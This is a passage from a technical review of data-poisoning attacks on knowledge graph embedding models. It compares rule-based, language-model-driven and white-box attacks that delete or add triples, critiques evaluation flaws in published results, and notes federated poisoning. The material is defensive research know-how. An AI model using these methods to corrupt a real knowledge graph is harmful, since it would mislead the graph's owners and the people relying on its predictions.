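| (Karl, works_with, Joe) | 7.0 | 6.5, 6.1, 5.8 | 5.8 | +1.2 |
| (Karl, lives_in, Country_K) | 9.0 | 9.9, 9.6, 9.4 | 9.4 | −0.4 |

The second triple has the higher score, but the model rates several other countries as more likely than the one it contains. Judged by margin, the model has learned the first triple better.

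The right answer can have a positive margin and still be far from the top. In WN18RR, 1% of the rivals is about 400 entities, whereas in the tiny Nations graph the boundary is almost the same as the best rival's score. Gaps in the graph, as well as poor learning, can lower the margin. If a query has many correct answers and the graph lacks some of them, the missing ones count as rivals and raise the boundary. Memariani and colleagues consider this especially important in WN18RR, where most relations link one entity to many others.

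### Which margins matter

Memariani and colleagues ran experiments on seven graphs and six models, with budgets from 2% to 10%. They tested deletions and additions separately, unlike in the quantile attack. For deletions, they sorted the training triples by margin and compared five bands. The lowest and highest bands were the two ends of the list, each just large enough to fill the budget. The other three ran from 20% to 40%, 40% to 60% and 60% to 80% of the way through the list.

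The most damaging deletions usually came from the three middle bands. This resembles the quantile attack's results on dense graphs. Memariani and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the model has learned these triples well enough to use them but that they have less support than triples at the top.

To add triples, they kept the subject and relation of an existing triple and replaced its object with a rival. They grouped the rivals into five bands by the rivals' own margins and chose each replacement from one band. Rivals from the lowest band usually harmed the model most, while those from the highest often improved it, perhaps because some of the added triples were true facts missing from the graph. The largest such gain for ComplEx on WN18RR was 15.1% of its MRR.

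An untargeted attacker who adds triples must trade harm against stealth, because the most harmful additions are those the model finds least plausible, and a moderator with a KGE model would reject these first. Even without a moderator, additions did much less damage than deletions. With a budget of 10% on WN18RR, the most harmful deletions lowered the six models' MRR by an average of 22%, and the most harmful additions by 8%. Additions lowered DistMult's MRR by only 3.6%, whereas Zhao and colleagues' rule-guided additions had lowered it by 38% on the same graph. The rule-guided additions may have done more damage because false triples that support the same bad rule reinforce one another.

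These results are less certain than those for the quantiles. The study's 5,082 experiments are exactly enough to run each configuration once, so we can't tell how much chance affected the results. The main tables again give only the strongest result for each setting, which here means the best of five bands and a random baseline. Some results are erratic. As the deletion budget for Keci on FB15k-237 rose from 2% to 10% in equal steps, the largest losses were 10.1%, 7.8%, 23.7%, 12.3% and 60.9%.

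### Doing without the victim's scores

The margins in these experiments came from the model under attack. Memariani and colleagues then repeated the experiments as if its scores were unavailable, using an ensemble of surrogate models instead. The models' scores are on different scales, and the margins of RotatE and TransH, for example, cover a much narrower range than those of the other four. The attacker therefore converts each surrogate's margins into percentile ranks and averages them. If three surrogates place a triple at the 40th, 55th and 70th percentiles, its ensemble rank is 55, which puts it in the middle band.

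The table gives the largest MRR loss from deleting 10% of the triples, averaged over the six victims.

| Graph | Triples per entity | Chosen with the victim's scores | Chosen with the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nations | 285 | 12% | 14% |
| KINSHIP | 206 | 16% | 15% |
| UMLS | 97 | 23% | 22% |
| FB15k-237 | 43 | 21% | 23% |
| CoDEx-S | 36 | 17% | 14% |
| NELL-995-h100 | 5 | 11% | 15% |
| WN18RR | 5 | 22% | 26% |

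The ensemble did at least as well as the victim's own scores on four of the seven graphs, including the two sparsest. Averaging may help because it cancels some of the random variation that training introduces into a single model's scores. Memariani and colleagues conclude that the margins reflect the models' shared task of ranking answers more than any one scoring function.

However, the two columns would also be similar if the choice of triples hardly mattered, since losing a tenth of the graph does harm in itself. The 60.9% figure for Keci on FB15k-237 appears in both sets of results. It probably comes from random deletion, the baseline for both, because two different selections of triples would be unlikely to cause exactly the same loss. Memariani and colleagues report that random deletion was rarely the most damaging option. If the choice made no difference, random deletion should have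 been the most damaging in about one setting in six. The choice therefore seems to matter, but the summary tables do not show how much.

### Transfer between different types of model

Attacks that need a particular outcome depend more on how well the surrogate matches the victim. ROAR attacks systems that answer multi-step queries, such as how to protect against malware that targets a certain program. The attacker trains a surrogate and adjusts its vectors until the chosen queries lead to the chosen answer. The attacker then looks for false facts that would produce similar vectors after training.

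In *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Xi, Pang and colleagues (2021) suggested that such attacks would transfer to unknown models because TransE and a related model, TransR, behave alike. Their own test kept the same type of model and changed only the length of the surrogate's vectors and the depth of its neural networks. For queries about software vulnerabilities, the false facts raised the MRR of the attacker's answer by 0.53 before these changes and by 0.48 or 0.50 after them.

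*On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the work, used a surrogate with a different type of embedding from the victim's. For example, the surrogate represented a set of answers as a point, while the victim used a box-shaped region. The table gives the rise in the MRR of the attacker's answer for attacks that only added false facts to the graph.

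| Query about | Same type of embedding | Different type |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Fixes for vulnerabilities | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Diagnoses | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Treatments | 0.51 | 0.33 |

The attack transfers, as Xi and colleagues conclude, but it lost between a third and nearly three-quarters of its effect. They got better results by also adding misleading details to users' queries, which an attacker who can only edit the graph cannot do.

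The attacker in these tests had only 70% of the facts in the victim's security graph and 50% of those in the medical and general graphs. More facts would have helped only a little, but the attack became much weaker when the share fell below about 50% for the security graph and 30% for the others.

The ensemble in *Mind The Margins* may have transferred better because its task was easier. It had to find thousands of triples that were more useful than average, so mistakes about individual triples mattered little. ROAR adds a limited number of facts that must together lead to one specific answer, and whether they do depends on how the victim model combines its vectors.

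Even a surrogate of the same type will not reproduce the victim exactly. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) trained seven types of model repeatedly on the same graphs, changing only the random seeds. The MRR stayed fairly stable, but the models gave different answers to individual queries and placed different entities close together. The starting vectors, the order of the triples and the choice of false examples each caused about as much variation alone as all the random factors did together. Combining the models' answers by voting helped only a little. An attacker should therefore trust a surrogate more to identify a broad group of vulnerable triples than to find the one triple that a prediction depends on.

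### Poisoning through shared vectors

An attacker can also use a surrogate to poison federated training, in which several organisations keep their graphs private and build a joint model by sharing what their local models have learned through a server that combines it. Hospitals, for example, could do this without showing one another their records. A malicious participant cannot read or edit the victim's graph.

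*Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2024) describes an attack in which the attacker first infers which relations the victim's graph contains, then invents triples that support a false fact and trains a local "shadow" model on them. The attacker gradually submits this model's updates to the server, and the combined vectors carry the false fact into the victim's model. Against TransE on WN18RR, the attack succeeded every time and hardly affected the model's normal accuracy.

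## How black-box attacks compare with white-box attacks

Two studies, from 2022 and 2025, have tested black-box and white-box attacks on the same victim models. Both studies measure damage by the fall in the targets' MRR after retraining. But the MRR can also fall for reasons unrelated to the attack's edits, and the 2022 study found that the usual way of measuring the fall accounted for much of the damage reported in earlier results.

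### Losing accuracy without an attack

Betz and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*. They trained ComplEx on FB15k-237 and chose targets that it ranked first, so the MRR was 1.0. They then selected triples to delete and followed the evaluation procedure of Bhardwaj and colleagues, but did not retrain the model. The MRR fell to 0.756 even though the model's vectors and scores were unchanged. With the attack and retraining, the MRR fell to 0.619, so the procedure accounted for nearly two-thirds of the apparent damage. It accounted for three-quarters of the drop in Hits@1, which fell from 1.0 to 0.605 without the attack and to 0.475 with it.

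The cause was the filter set, the list of known true triples that the standard evaluation skips when it ranks the target. Before the attack, this set contained every training, validation and test triple. After the attack, the procedure removed the deleted triples and every non-target test triple from it. True answers that the filter had hidden then reappeared in the rankings, sometimes above the target.

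In this invented example, the target is (Mika, acted_in, Film A), and the attacker selects (Mika, acted_in, Film B) for deletion.

| Candidate | Status | Score | Rank with full filter | Rank with reduced filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film C | True, in the test set but not a target | 9.1 | Skipped | 1 |
| Film B | True, selected for deletion | 8.7 | Skipped | 2 |
| Film A | The target | 8.2 | 1 | 3 |
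| Film D | False | 7.5 | 2 | 4 |

No score has changed, but the target's reciprocal rank drops from 1 to 0.33. FB15k-237 has 20,438 test triples, so choosing 100 targets removes the other 20,338 from the filter.

The reduced filter also lets an attack look successful without harming the model. Betz and colleagues point out that a program could search the training set for another correct answer that the model scores above the target, and choose that triple for deletion. Attacks that look for triples similar to the target may often do this by accident, because two facts about Mika's films have much in common. This could be one reason deletion by cosine similarity looked better in the older results. Against DistMult on FB15k-237, it left the MRR 0.10 lower than random deletion did in the 2021 experiments, but only 0.04 lower under the corrected procedure.

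Either filter is acceptable on its own. The owner of a poisoned graph would not know that the deleted facts were true and might well see them among the model's predictions. But other missing facts would appear there too, both before and after the attack, so comparing the two results requires using the same filter for both.

The corrected procedure keeps the original filter after deletions. After additions, it also puts the false triples into the filter, because a model that had memorised them would otherwise rank them above the targets, and the evaluation would count this as damage. Without edits or retraining, the MRR now stays at 1.0.

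As a further control, Betz and colleagues retrained the model on the unaltered graph. Training is partly random, and the experimenters choose targets that one training run ranked first. Some of these probably came first by a narrow margin, so a new run will rank a few of them lower even if the data are the same. Retraining alone barely lowered ComplEx's MRR on WN18RR, to 0.981, but lowered it to 0.853 on FB15k-237.

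### Rules against seven white-box attacks

Betz and colleagues used this procedure to compare their rule-based attack with seven white-box attacks: the direct attack of Zhang and colleagues, three versions of gradient similarity and three of instance similarity. They attacked ComplEx, DistMult and ConvE, making one edit for each of 100 random targets that the victim model had ranked first in both directions. They made all 100 edits before retraining, assuming that an edit meant for one target would seldom affect another. Because results from the 2021 code varied substantially between runs, they averaged five runs. They left out Gradient Rollback after its developers pointed to possible mistakes in the 2021 version.

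The table gives the targets' MRR after each attack. The white-box column shows the result of the most damaging of the seven attacks for that row, and the random edits are to triples near the target.

| Graph and edit | Victim | Best white-box | Rules | Random | Retraining alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, deletion | ComplEx | 0.272 | 0.278 | 0.890 | 0.981 |
| WN18RR, deletion | DistMult | 0.237 | 0.244 | 0.916 | 0.992 |
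| WN18RR, deletion | ConvE | 0.174 | 0.175 | 0.901 | 0.998 |
| WN18RR, addition | ComplEx | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.982 | 0.983 |
| WN18RR, addition | DistMult | 0.890 | 0.876 | 0.995 | 0.993 |
| WN18RR, addition | ConvE | 0.927 | 0.878 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| FB15k-237, deletion | ComplEx | 0.814 | 0.817 | 0.873 | 0.853 |
| FB15k-237, deletion | DistMult | 0.817 | 0.822 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| FB15k-237, deletion | ConvE | 0.777 | 0.775 | 0.818 | 0.821 |
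| FB15k-237, addition | ComplEx | 0.845 | 0.856 | 0.863 | 0.865 |
| FB15k-237, addition | DistMult | 0.828 | 0.843 | 0.870 | 0.870 |
| FB15k-237, addition | ConvE | 0.779 | 0.799 | 0.788 | 0.820 |

The rule-based attack came first or second in 17 of 24 comparisons. Those comparisons come from 12 experiments, each counted once for MRR and once for Hits@1, although the two metrics usually move together. By MRR alone, the rule-based attack did the most damage in four of the 12 experiments. For deletions on WN18RR, where the attacks matter most, it came within 0.007 of the best white-box attack on every victim model.

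Even these narrow gaps somewhat understate how well the rules did, because the white-box figures come from more than one attack. Comparing triple vectors by Euclidean distance was the best white-box method in five rows, but its deletions against ConvE on WN18RR left the MRR at 0.960 and did less harm than random deletions. The strongest white-box attack overall, gradient similarity measured by cosine, left an average MRR of 0.694 across all 12 experiments, compared with 0.686 for the rules. Most of that difference comes from one row, the additions against ConvE on WN18RR.

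The ranking of the attacks means much less on FB15k-237. Retraining accounts for 0.147 of ComplEx's total loss of 0.183 after rule-based deletions, so the attack accounts for 0.036. ComplEx did better after random deletions (0.873) than after retraining on the full graph (0.853). Losing data should not help, so this difference of 0.02 is a rough estimate of the noise that remains after averaging five runs. The gap between the rules and the best white-box attack is far smaller, at 0.003. In the last row, random additions did more damage than the rules.

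A budget of one edit may be too small to show a difference between the methods on a graph this dense. *From Latent to Lucid*, which compares ways of explaining KGE predictions, lets a rule-based explainer and Kelpie return several triples for each prediction.

### Three black-box attacks on four victims

In *LLMAtKGE*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested three black-box attacks: their own language-model attack, the rule-based attack, and PLM-Attack, which compares triples as text. For white-box attacks, they used the direct attack and influence functions. They added TransE as a fourth victim model and again allowed one edit per target. The first table gives the targets' MRR after deletions.

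| Graph | Victim | Direct | Influence functions | Rules | PLM-Attack | LLMAtKGE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
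| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The second gives the MRR after additions.

| Graph | Victim | Direct | Influence functions | Rules | PLM-Attack | LLMAtKGE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | DistMult | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
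| WN18RR | ComplEx | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| WN18RR | ConvE | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| WN18RR | TransE | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| FB15k-237 | DistMult | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| FB15k-237 | ComplEx | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| FB15k-237 | ConvE | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| FB15k-237 | TransE | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

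LLMAtKGE did the most damage of the three black-box attacks in eight of the 16 rows. Its lead was clearest for deletions on WN18RR against DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE. PLM-Attack was best in four rows, all against DistMult or ComplEx on FB15k-237. The rule-based attack was best in three rows, all on WN18RR: deletions against TransE, and additions against DistMult and ComplEx. It tied with LLMAtKGE for additions against TransE on WN18RR.

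Li and colleagues' method beat PLM-Attack in 12 of the 16 rows in their table, and its deletions against DistMult on FB15k-237 were hardly better than random deletions. These results do not support their conclusion that the method "consistently outperforms" the strongest existing black-box attacks.

Its lead on WN18RR is also partly due to using the best prompt for each victim model. With the least effective of the four prompts, it damaged DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE slightly less than the rules did, but it stayed ahead with any of the other three prompts.

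### Do black-box attacks surpass white-box attacks?

Li and colleagues also report that their attack, LLMAtKGE, surpasses white-box attacks in many cases. Taken at face value, the figures favour black-box attacks even more strongly. The best of the three black-box attacks did more damage than the better of the two white-box attacks in 12 of the 16 rows, tied in two, and lost the other two by only 0.01. LLMAtKGE alone had a much closer record, with eight wins, seven losses and a tie.

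LLMAtKGE's most striking win is against ConvE on WN18RR, where it lowered the MRR to 0.14, while the better white-box attack lowered it only to 0.71. But the comparison leaves out gradient similarity, which had been the most effective white-box approach against this victim. In the 2022 experiments, two versions of it lowered ConvE's MRR to 0.174 and 0.175.

Those figures cannot go directly into the 2025 table because the two studies used different targets, but both studies include the rule-based attack, which allows an indirect comparison. In 2022, the rule-based and gradient-similarity attacks did almost equal damage to ConvE on WN18RR. In 2025, the rule-based attack lowered the MRR to 0.22. If gradient similarity had matched it again, LLMAtKGE would still have done the most damage, but its lead would have been about 0.08 instead of 0.57. The same reasoning suggests a lead of about 0.07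 for attacks on DistMult. This indirect evidence suggests that the absence of some attacks from the 2025 table exaggerates the language model's advantage on WN18RR but does not account for all of it.

The result for influence functions against ConvE is also odd. In the 2025 table they leave the MRR at 0.86, the same as random deletion, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues had reduced it to 0.22 with the same technique on the same graph. Other figures differ too, and the 2025 column as a whole looks more like the 2021 results for Euclidean distance between triple vectors:

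| Deletions | 2025, "influence functions" | 2021, influence functions | 2021, Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The last two rows fit influence functions better, so the match is incomplete. But Li and colleagues use the label "influence-based" for attacks that calculate "the similarity among triple embeddings", and they cite the 2021 study as an example. They may have run an instance-similarity attack and called it influence functions, or they may have tuned an influence function badly. In either case, the column doesn't reliably show how effective influence functions can be against ConvE.

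### Different baselines on FB15k-237

The two comparisons also differ in how much damage random deletion does on FB15k-237. It leaves DistMult's MRR at 0.87 in the 2022 study and 0.66 in the 2025 study. The table lists these results with those from 2021, all for deletions on FB15k-237.

| Attack | Victim | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | DistMult | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Random | ComplEx | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
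| Random | ConvE | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Direct | DistMult | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Direct | ComplEx | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Direct | ConvE | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The 2025 figures are close to the 2021 figures, which predate the correction. This is probably because Li and colleagues used the old evaluation with its shrinking filter. That is an inference, since they do not specify their filter or the number of targets and runs, and they did not test retraining alone. Their choice of targets is unlikely to be the reason. They attacked only test triples that all four models ranked first, and such triples should keep their high ranks after retraining better than average, which would raise the MRR.

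If the evaluation used the old filter, the results for FB15k-237 are weak evidence of which attack is best. PLM-Attack's wins there would be particularly doubtful because it picks the triple whose wording is closest to the target's. That triple will often be another correct answer to the same query, and removing that answer from the filter can lower the target's rank without affecting the model.

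The filter affects results on WN18RR much less. The attack based on cosine gradient similarity lowered ConvE's MRR to 0.20 in the 2021 experiments and 0.174 in the 2022 experiments, while random deletion lowered DistMult's MRR to 0.87 in 2021 and 0.92 in 2022. The large differences between attacks on WN18RR should therefore hold under either procedure.

It is unclear how many WN18RR targets the 2025 experiments used. In the experiments of Bhardwaj and colleagues, TransE ranked only 15 of the WN18RR test triples first. If the 2025 version of TransE was no better, at most 15 triples could have met the condition that all four models rank them first. But the 2025 results for DistMult include Hits@1 values of 0.19 for one attack and 0.20 for another. A single run over 15 targets could not produce both values, because it gives 30 rankings and Hits@1 would change in steps of about 0.03. Perhaps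 TransE was better trained, the figures are averages over several runs, or each victim had its own targets. The margins on WN18RR would be convincing with 100 targets but much less so with 15.

### What the comparison establishes

For deletions on WN18RR, an attacker who has only the graph can do as much damage as the best published white-box attacks. This is the best-supported result, because the 2022 study used the corrected filter, five runs and a wide range of white-box attacks. It also fits the finding that the rules performed almost equally to the attack of Sun and colleagues, which uses the victim's scoring function as well as the graph.

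Results on WN18RR give some support to the stronger claim that black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. On that dataset, LLMAtKGE's deletions probably do more damage than any white-box attack's deletions in either study, except against TransE. To confirm this, Li and colleagues would need to repeat the test with gradient similarity, a fixed prompt and a known number of targets.

The black-box results show that existing white-box attacks gain little from their extra information, but they leave open how much a better white-box attack could gain. A white-box attacker has the graph as well as the model, and can therefore run any data-only attack, including the rule-based one. The attacker could also generate one candidate edit with each method, retrain a copy of the victim model with each edit, and keep the most harmful one. With 100 targets and eight methods, this would take at most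 800 training runs, which is slow but possible for a small model. A data-only attacker could not test candidates on the victim model this way.

### Deletions and additions

In the 2022 experiments on WN18RR, rule-based deletions lowered the MRR by an average of 0.76 more than retraining alone did, and additions by 0.12 more. On FB15k-237, the averages were 0.04 for deletions and 0.02 for additions. White-box deletions also lower the MRR more than white-box additions, so the weakness of additions does not come from the attacker's lack of access to the model.

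The 2025 results for FB15k-237 probably don't contradict this, although additions there look about as harmful as deletions. Even random additions and random deletions both lower DistMult's MRR to 0.66. Removing a random true triple and inserting a random false one are unlikely to do the same large amount of harm, so retraining and the filter probably caused most of the fall.

The rule-based attack works best when adding triples to WN18RR. In the 2022 study, it beat all seven white-box attacks on all three victim models. In the 2025 study, it beat both white-box attacks on all four victims, and another black-box attack did better only against ConvE, by 0.01. Because two studies agree, this result is more credible than most of the finer rankings. Betz and colleagues do not explain the advantage. It may come from their random choice of replacement entity, which produces what they call a "senseless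 statement" about one of the target's entities, whereas LLMAtKGE looks for a replacement related in meaning. Both studies measure only damage, and an attacker whose triples have to pass a human check might prefer related replacements even if they do less damage.

Neither comparison includes the decoy attacks from *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, which were designed for additions. On WN18RR, the symmetry version did far more damage to DistMult than any of the additions above, although it used two triples per target and a looser choice of targets. Bhardwaj and colleagues left a detailed comparison of these attacks with their instance-attribution additions for future work. The comparisons therefore show the rules beating only additions that corrupt a single supporting fact. Since the symmetry attack needs very little information about the model, a data-only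 version of it might also do better than the rules.

The most surprising addition result is LLMAtKGE's against TransE on FB15k-237, where it lowered the MRR to 0.65. Every other addition attack, including random addition, left the MRR between 0.73 and 0.75. LLMAtKGE's additions did almost as much damage to TransE as its deletions did. Li and colleagues credit their framework with finding deceptive entities, but that does not explain why the effect is so much stronger for TransE than for the other three models. The paper does not state the number of runs, so it is hard to rule out chance.

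### Why untargeted results do not fit the same scale

Zhao and colleagues object to targeted attacks partly because the targets are given in advance. This objection also applies to the black-box attacks above. They choose their edits without using the model, but the experimenters choose the targets from the facts that the victim model ranked first. A real attacker with access only to the data would not know which facts those were.

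This way of choosing targets also changes what the MRR measures. In the targeted experiments, it starts at 1.0 by design, while Zhao and colleagues measure it over the whole test set, where DistMult starts at 0.393 on WN18RR. Their rule-guided attack deleted about 8,700 triples and lowered the MRR to 0.334, a loss of 15%. The targeted rule-based attack deleted 100 triples and lowered the MRR of its targets by 76%. Because the two percentages are based on different sets of triples, their ratio does not measure the relative strength of the attacks.

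The two can be roughly compared on one scale for WN18RR. Its test set has 2,924 triples, so 100 targets make up 3.4% of it. If the targets' average reciprocal rank falls from 1.0 to 0.244 and nothing else changes, the MRR of the whole test set falls by only 0.026, compared with 0.059 for the untargeted attack. On FB15k-237, 100 targets are about 0.5% of the test set, and the rules lower DistMult's MRR on them by 0.178. The overall MRR would then fall by less than 0.001, which an owner who monitored only average accuracy would probably never notice.

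The targeted attack does far more harm per edit, even on this scale, but its advantage depends on knowing the targets. Deleting one triple for each test triple in WN18RR would take about 2,900 edits, a third of the untargeted attack's budget, and the attacker would need the whole test set to choose the deletions.

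## Why access to the data is often enough, and what defenders can do

A KGE model's vectors are determined by the training graph, the scoring function and some random choices in training, and only the graph contains facts. Any link between two entities, such as Karl and Joe, in the trained vectors came from a triple or a pattern across many triples, which anyone with a copy of the graph can look for. White-box access shows which parts of this evidence the model came to depend on, but it adds no new evidence about the target.

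That knowledge helps little when a single triple provides almost all the evidence, because any sensible method will find that triple, or when the evidence is spread over many triples, because deleting any one of them does little harm. Targets in WN18RR often depend on one triple and those in FB15k-237 on several, which would explain why the best black-box and white-box deletions did almost equal damage on both graphs. White-box access should help more in cases such as Michael Fisher's employer, where two rules had nearly the same confidence but ComplEx relied mostly on the fact behind one of them.

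### Reverse facts in WN18RR

The WN18RR test set contains (breakable, related_form, break), and the training graph contains the reverse triple, (break, related_form, breakable). In *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Betz and colleagues present the test triple as a typical target for WN18RR. The rule that related_form holds in both directions has a confidence of 0.92, so the attacker deletes the reverse triple, which removes most of the evidence for the test triple.

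A confidence of 0.92 is about as high as the rule could get, because the validation and test sets hold 6,168 of WN18RR's 93,003 triples, or 6.6%. Even for a perfectly symmetric relation, a random split would put the reverse of a training triple in the training graph only 93.4% of the time. Most of the rule's apparent errors are therefore probably true facts in the other two sets. Likewise, about 93% of the test triples with a symmetric relation should have their reverse in the training graph.

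This is left over from an older problem. Dettmers and colleagues cite an estimate that inverse relations leaked 94% of WN18 and 81% of FB15k into the test sets. They made WN18RR by dropping seven relations, including one of the pair "hypernym" and "hyponym". But *Predicting Semantic Relations using Global Graph Properties* (2018) points out that four symmetric relations remain: "also see", "derivationally related form", "similar to" and "verb group". Each of these is its own inverse, so dropping one relation from each pair doesn't help. To prevent this leakage, the dataset's makers would have had to keep both directions of each link in the same set.

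### How the choice of targets favours the attacker

Experimenters usually attack only the test triples the victim model ranked first in both directions. Betz and colleagues noticed that this rule fills the target set with reverse facts, because a model gets those right most easily.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 35 of every 100 test triples have their reverse in the training graph, and that the model ranks 90% of these first in both directions but only 10% of the others. The targets, which are the triples ranked first in both directions, would then be 31.5 triples with a reverse and 6.5 without one. Triples with a reverse would make up 83% of the targets, though they are only 35% of the test set.

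The same rule selects very different targets for TransE, which handles symmetry badly. In Bhardwaj's experiments, none of its 15 eligible targets on WN18RR used a symmetric relation. Eight linked a word to its subject area, and the rest concerned parts, members or instances. The low figures for deletions against DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE on this graph therefore come mainly from one easy kind of prediction. Reporting results separately for targets with and without a reverse fact would show how well each attack works on those without one.

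### Several supports for one fact

To find out why their attack had so little effect on FB15k-237, Betz and colleagues attacked the same target several times, each time suppressing the triples they had already deleted. This showed them that Miyuki Sawashiro's home and profession were the other evidence for her nationality. They found many other targets with several strong supports, but did not count those targets.

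Bhardwaj describes a similar case, in which the target was the fact that J. K. Rowling wrote the story of the film *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince*. One white-box method deleted the fact that she wrote the story of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, and another deleted the link between the two films. Both choices were sensible, but neither changed the target's rank. The films share a cast and genres and were nominated for similar awards, so the graph still contained plenty of evidence that they belonged together. Even the worst-hit ComplEx target on FB15k-237 fell only about 150 places, in a graph of about 14,500 entities.

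Bhardwaj also thinks that odd facts in FB15k-237 weaken the attacks. Freebase used intermediate nodes for facts with more than two participants, and the makers of the benchmark removed those nodes and joined the relations on either side. One resulting triple links the film *The Reader* directly to "Sound Mixer", leaving out the person who did the job. It is hard to say which other triple should support such a fact.

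### What one deletion can and cannot show

To remove all rule-based support for a target, an attacker must delete at least one triple from every explanation of it. If the explanations share no triples, the attacker needs one deletion per explanation.

Suppose three independent rules predict a target fact, each through a different triple, with confidences of 0.76, 0.60 and 0.50. The chance that at least one rule is right is 1 − (0.24 × 0.40 × 0.50), or about 0.95. Deleting the triple behind the strongest rule lowers this to 0.80, deleting the next lowers it to 0.50, and deleting the third lowers it to zero. Each deletion lowers the chance by more than the one before. A test that allows only one edit may therefore make a well-supported fact look much safer than it would be against an attacker who can make three.

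Sun and colleagues call a budget of four facts more practical, but of the methods they compared, only their own and Kelpie could use it. Their method beat Kelpie in 22 of 24 settings. Its way of combining rules also helped with single deletions on FB15k-237, where its effect on the MRR was on average 43.8% larger than that of Betz and colleagues' attack. So the attacker's choice still matters somewhat when a fact has several supports, even though one deletion does limited damage.

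Memariani and colleagues' untargeted deletions in *Mind The Margins* show how damage grows with the budget. When the budget rose fivefold, from 2% to 10%, the largest loss for each of the six models, averaged across models, grew by a factor of 4.3 on FB15k-237, 3.4 on KINSHIP and 3.3 on UMLS, but only 2.2 on NELL-995-h100 and 1.8 on WN18RR. This pattern would be expected if the first deletions already break many predictions in a sparse graph, while predictions in a dense graph fail more gradually. The tiny Nations graph is an exception, with a factor of 2.1 despite its density. Each figure also comes from the most damaging of six selections, which probably inflates the losses at small budgets.

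Adding more false facts does not always make an attack more effective. Xi and colleagues found that their attack on query-answering systems came close to its best results with 50 to 100 false facts, combined with one or two misleading details in the query. With 200 false facts, some of their attacks became weaker. The attack evaluates each fact individually, so facts in a large set can reduce one another's effect.

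### Why additions usually do less harm

Unlike deleting a fact, adding one doesn't remove evidence for the target. Li and colleagues think their three centrality measures worked about equally well on WN18RR because the reverse facts remained and supported the targets too strongly for any replacement entity to outweigh them.

DistMult's formula suggests a further reason. Let **z** be the entry-by-entry product of the target's relation and object vectors, and **z′** the same product for a false triple about the same subject. Training on the false triple pushes the subject's vector roughly along **z′**. If the vector moves a distance $\epsilon$, the target's score changes by

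$$\Delta f = \epsilon\,\lVert \mathbf{z}\rVert \cos(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{z}')$$

Two unrelated vectors of 200 numbers are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 1/√200, or 0.07, above or below zero. Most of the push from an arbitrary false triple is therefore in directions that do not affect the target. For the target's reverse triple, **z′** equals **z** and the cosine is exactly 1, so deleting that triple removes a push that was entirely in the target's favour. An attacker with white-box access can search for false triples with a strongly negative cosine, but has to build them from the entities and relations in the graph.

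Additions can also improve the model by accident. The largest gain in Memariani and colleagues' experiments, 24.7% for ComplEx on WN18RR, came from additions chosen with the ensemble of surrogates.

False triples do more harm when they exploit a pattern, as in the symmetry attack on DistMult and the rule-guided additions of Zhao and colleagues. How much more depends on the model's geometry. Suppose the attacker wants to raise a decoy (s, r, o′) and adds its reverse, (o′, r, s). In DistMult, the decoy gets exactly the same score as the added triple. In TransE, a perfect fit to the added triple means that **o′** = **s** − **r**, so the decoy's score is

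$$-\lVert \mathbf{s}+\mathbf{r}-(\mathbf{s}-\mathbf{r})\rVert = -2\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert$$

The decoy does well only if the relation's vector is short. TransE learns short vectors for symmetric relations, but hierarchical relations need longer ones, which give the target some protection.

ComplEx can represent a pair of inverse relations, which probably explains why it is vulnerable to inversion attacks on WN18. Bhardwaj and colleagues found symmetry more effective against DistMult, ConvE and TransE, even on that graph. Among the seven models that Zhao and colleagues attacked, R-GCN resisted additions best on both graphs, but it was sensitive to deletions. A model that resists additions may therefore still be a poor choice for an owner who worries mainly about deletions.

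### Defences tested against an attack

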